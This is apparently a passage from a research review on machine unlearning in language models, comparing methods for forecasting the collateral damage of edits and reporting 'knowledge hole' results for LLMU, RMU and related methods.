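A predictor that learned from past runs made better use of the text. It used embeddings of the new task and the old examples. Its forecasts of which answers an instruction-tuned OLMo-7B would get wrong had an F1 score of 55.5, slightly below the 58.2 of the best method based on patterns of past forgetting. But when OLMo-1B was fine-tuned on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the embedding predictor's error was about a quarter larger than that of the pattern-based methods.

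Jin and Ren also tested whether the predictions could help reduce forgetting. They mixed a few old documents into the fine-tuning and compared ways of choosing which ones to repeat. Choosing documents by the dot product of gradients reduced forgetting no more than choosing at random. Using the pattern of past forgetting to choose vulnerable documents gave a small but statistically significant improvement in most tests.

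Three differences help explain why text distance predicted damage well for Su and colleagues but badly in Jin and Ren's study. Su and colleagues averaged damage over sets of passages, which removes much of the noise in individual documents. Their forget sets came from well-separated topics, while Jin and Ren's fine-tuning tasks were often types of exercise, such as summarising or paraphrasing, which can apply to any subject. They also used gradient ascent on passages about a topic, which directly worsens the model's performance on that topic. Removing virology is closer in these respects to the PreUnlearn edits than to Jin and Ren's fine-tuning, so text distance is a reasonable first forecast of the damage.

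None of these studies compares text features with importance measures for removals, but the PreUnlearn data would allow it. The comparison would need only one averaged gradient for each set of 50 passages, and the same calculation could produce diagonal Fisher scores. Adding the gradient dot products and Fisher overlaps to the 80 text features would show whether these measures improve the forecast for a topic left out of training.

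### Damage that benchmarks miss

A forecast can also be accurate about the wrong outcome. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before an edit but not after it. They call these knowledge holes. (This is a different team from the one behind *Where Identity Lives*.)

They took keywords from the forget set, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and discarded any questions that the forget set could help answer. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means an incomplete or meaningless reply. Three of the edits removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from a Mistral model with seven billion weights. The fourth, Li and colleagues' RMU edit, targeted hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent, retain training, and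 training on irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts.

| Method | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | Nearby questions graded 1 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 | 38.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 | 75.2% |
| NPO with retain training | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 | 31.7% |
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 | 45.7% |

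No answer to a nearby question scored a 1 before the edits. Afterward, between a third and three-quarters of these answers were useless, although MMLU fell by at most 2.3 points. LLMU lowered both MMLU and MT-Bench scores more than gradient ascent with a KL penalty did, but it ruined only about half as many answers near the target. A developer could therefore forecast both benchmark scores perfectly and still choose the edit that does far more damage near the target, where damage is most likely.

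The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to write valid questions that the edited model would fail, and 98.7% of the questions found for RMU received a 1. The search kept only questions that had produced the worst possible answers, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the edited model fails, but it does show that such questions are easy to find. The questions found for RMU were similar in meaning to those built from keywords, which is more evidence that RMU's damage stays close to the target. Models given the other edits also failed on questions about broader, seemingly unrelated subjects.

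The way researchers define damage can limit where they find it. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a loss as a knowledge hole only if the harmless input lies close to the forget set in the model's feature space. A test built on that definition is useful for finding nearby damage, but it can't show whether closeness predicts damage because it leaves out losses on more distant inputs.

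Ko, Just and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding the failed questions to the retain set and running the LLMU edit again. The average grade on nearby questions rose from 3.5 to 6.1, then fell to 2.4 and rose to 4.7 over the next two rounds. In every round, a new search found more questions that the model failed almost as badly as before. They conclude that developers need to predict which harmless knowledge is at risk before the edit. But choosing a retain set from that prediction changes the edit, so the developer would have to repeat the forecast with the new retain set.
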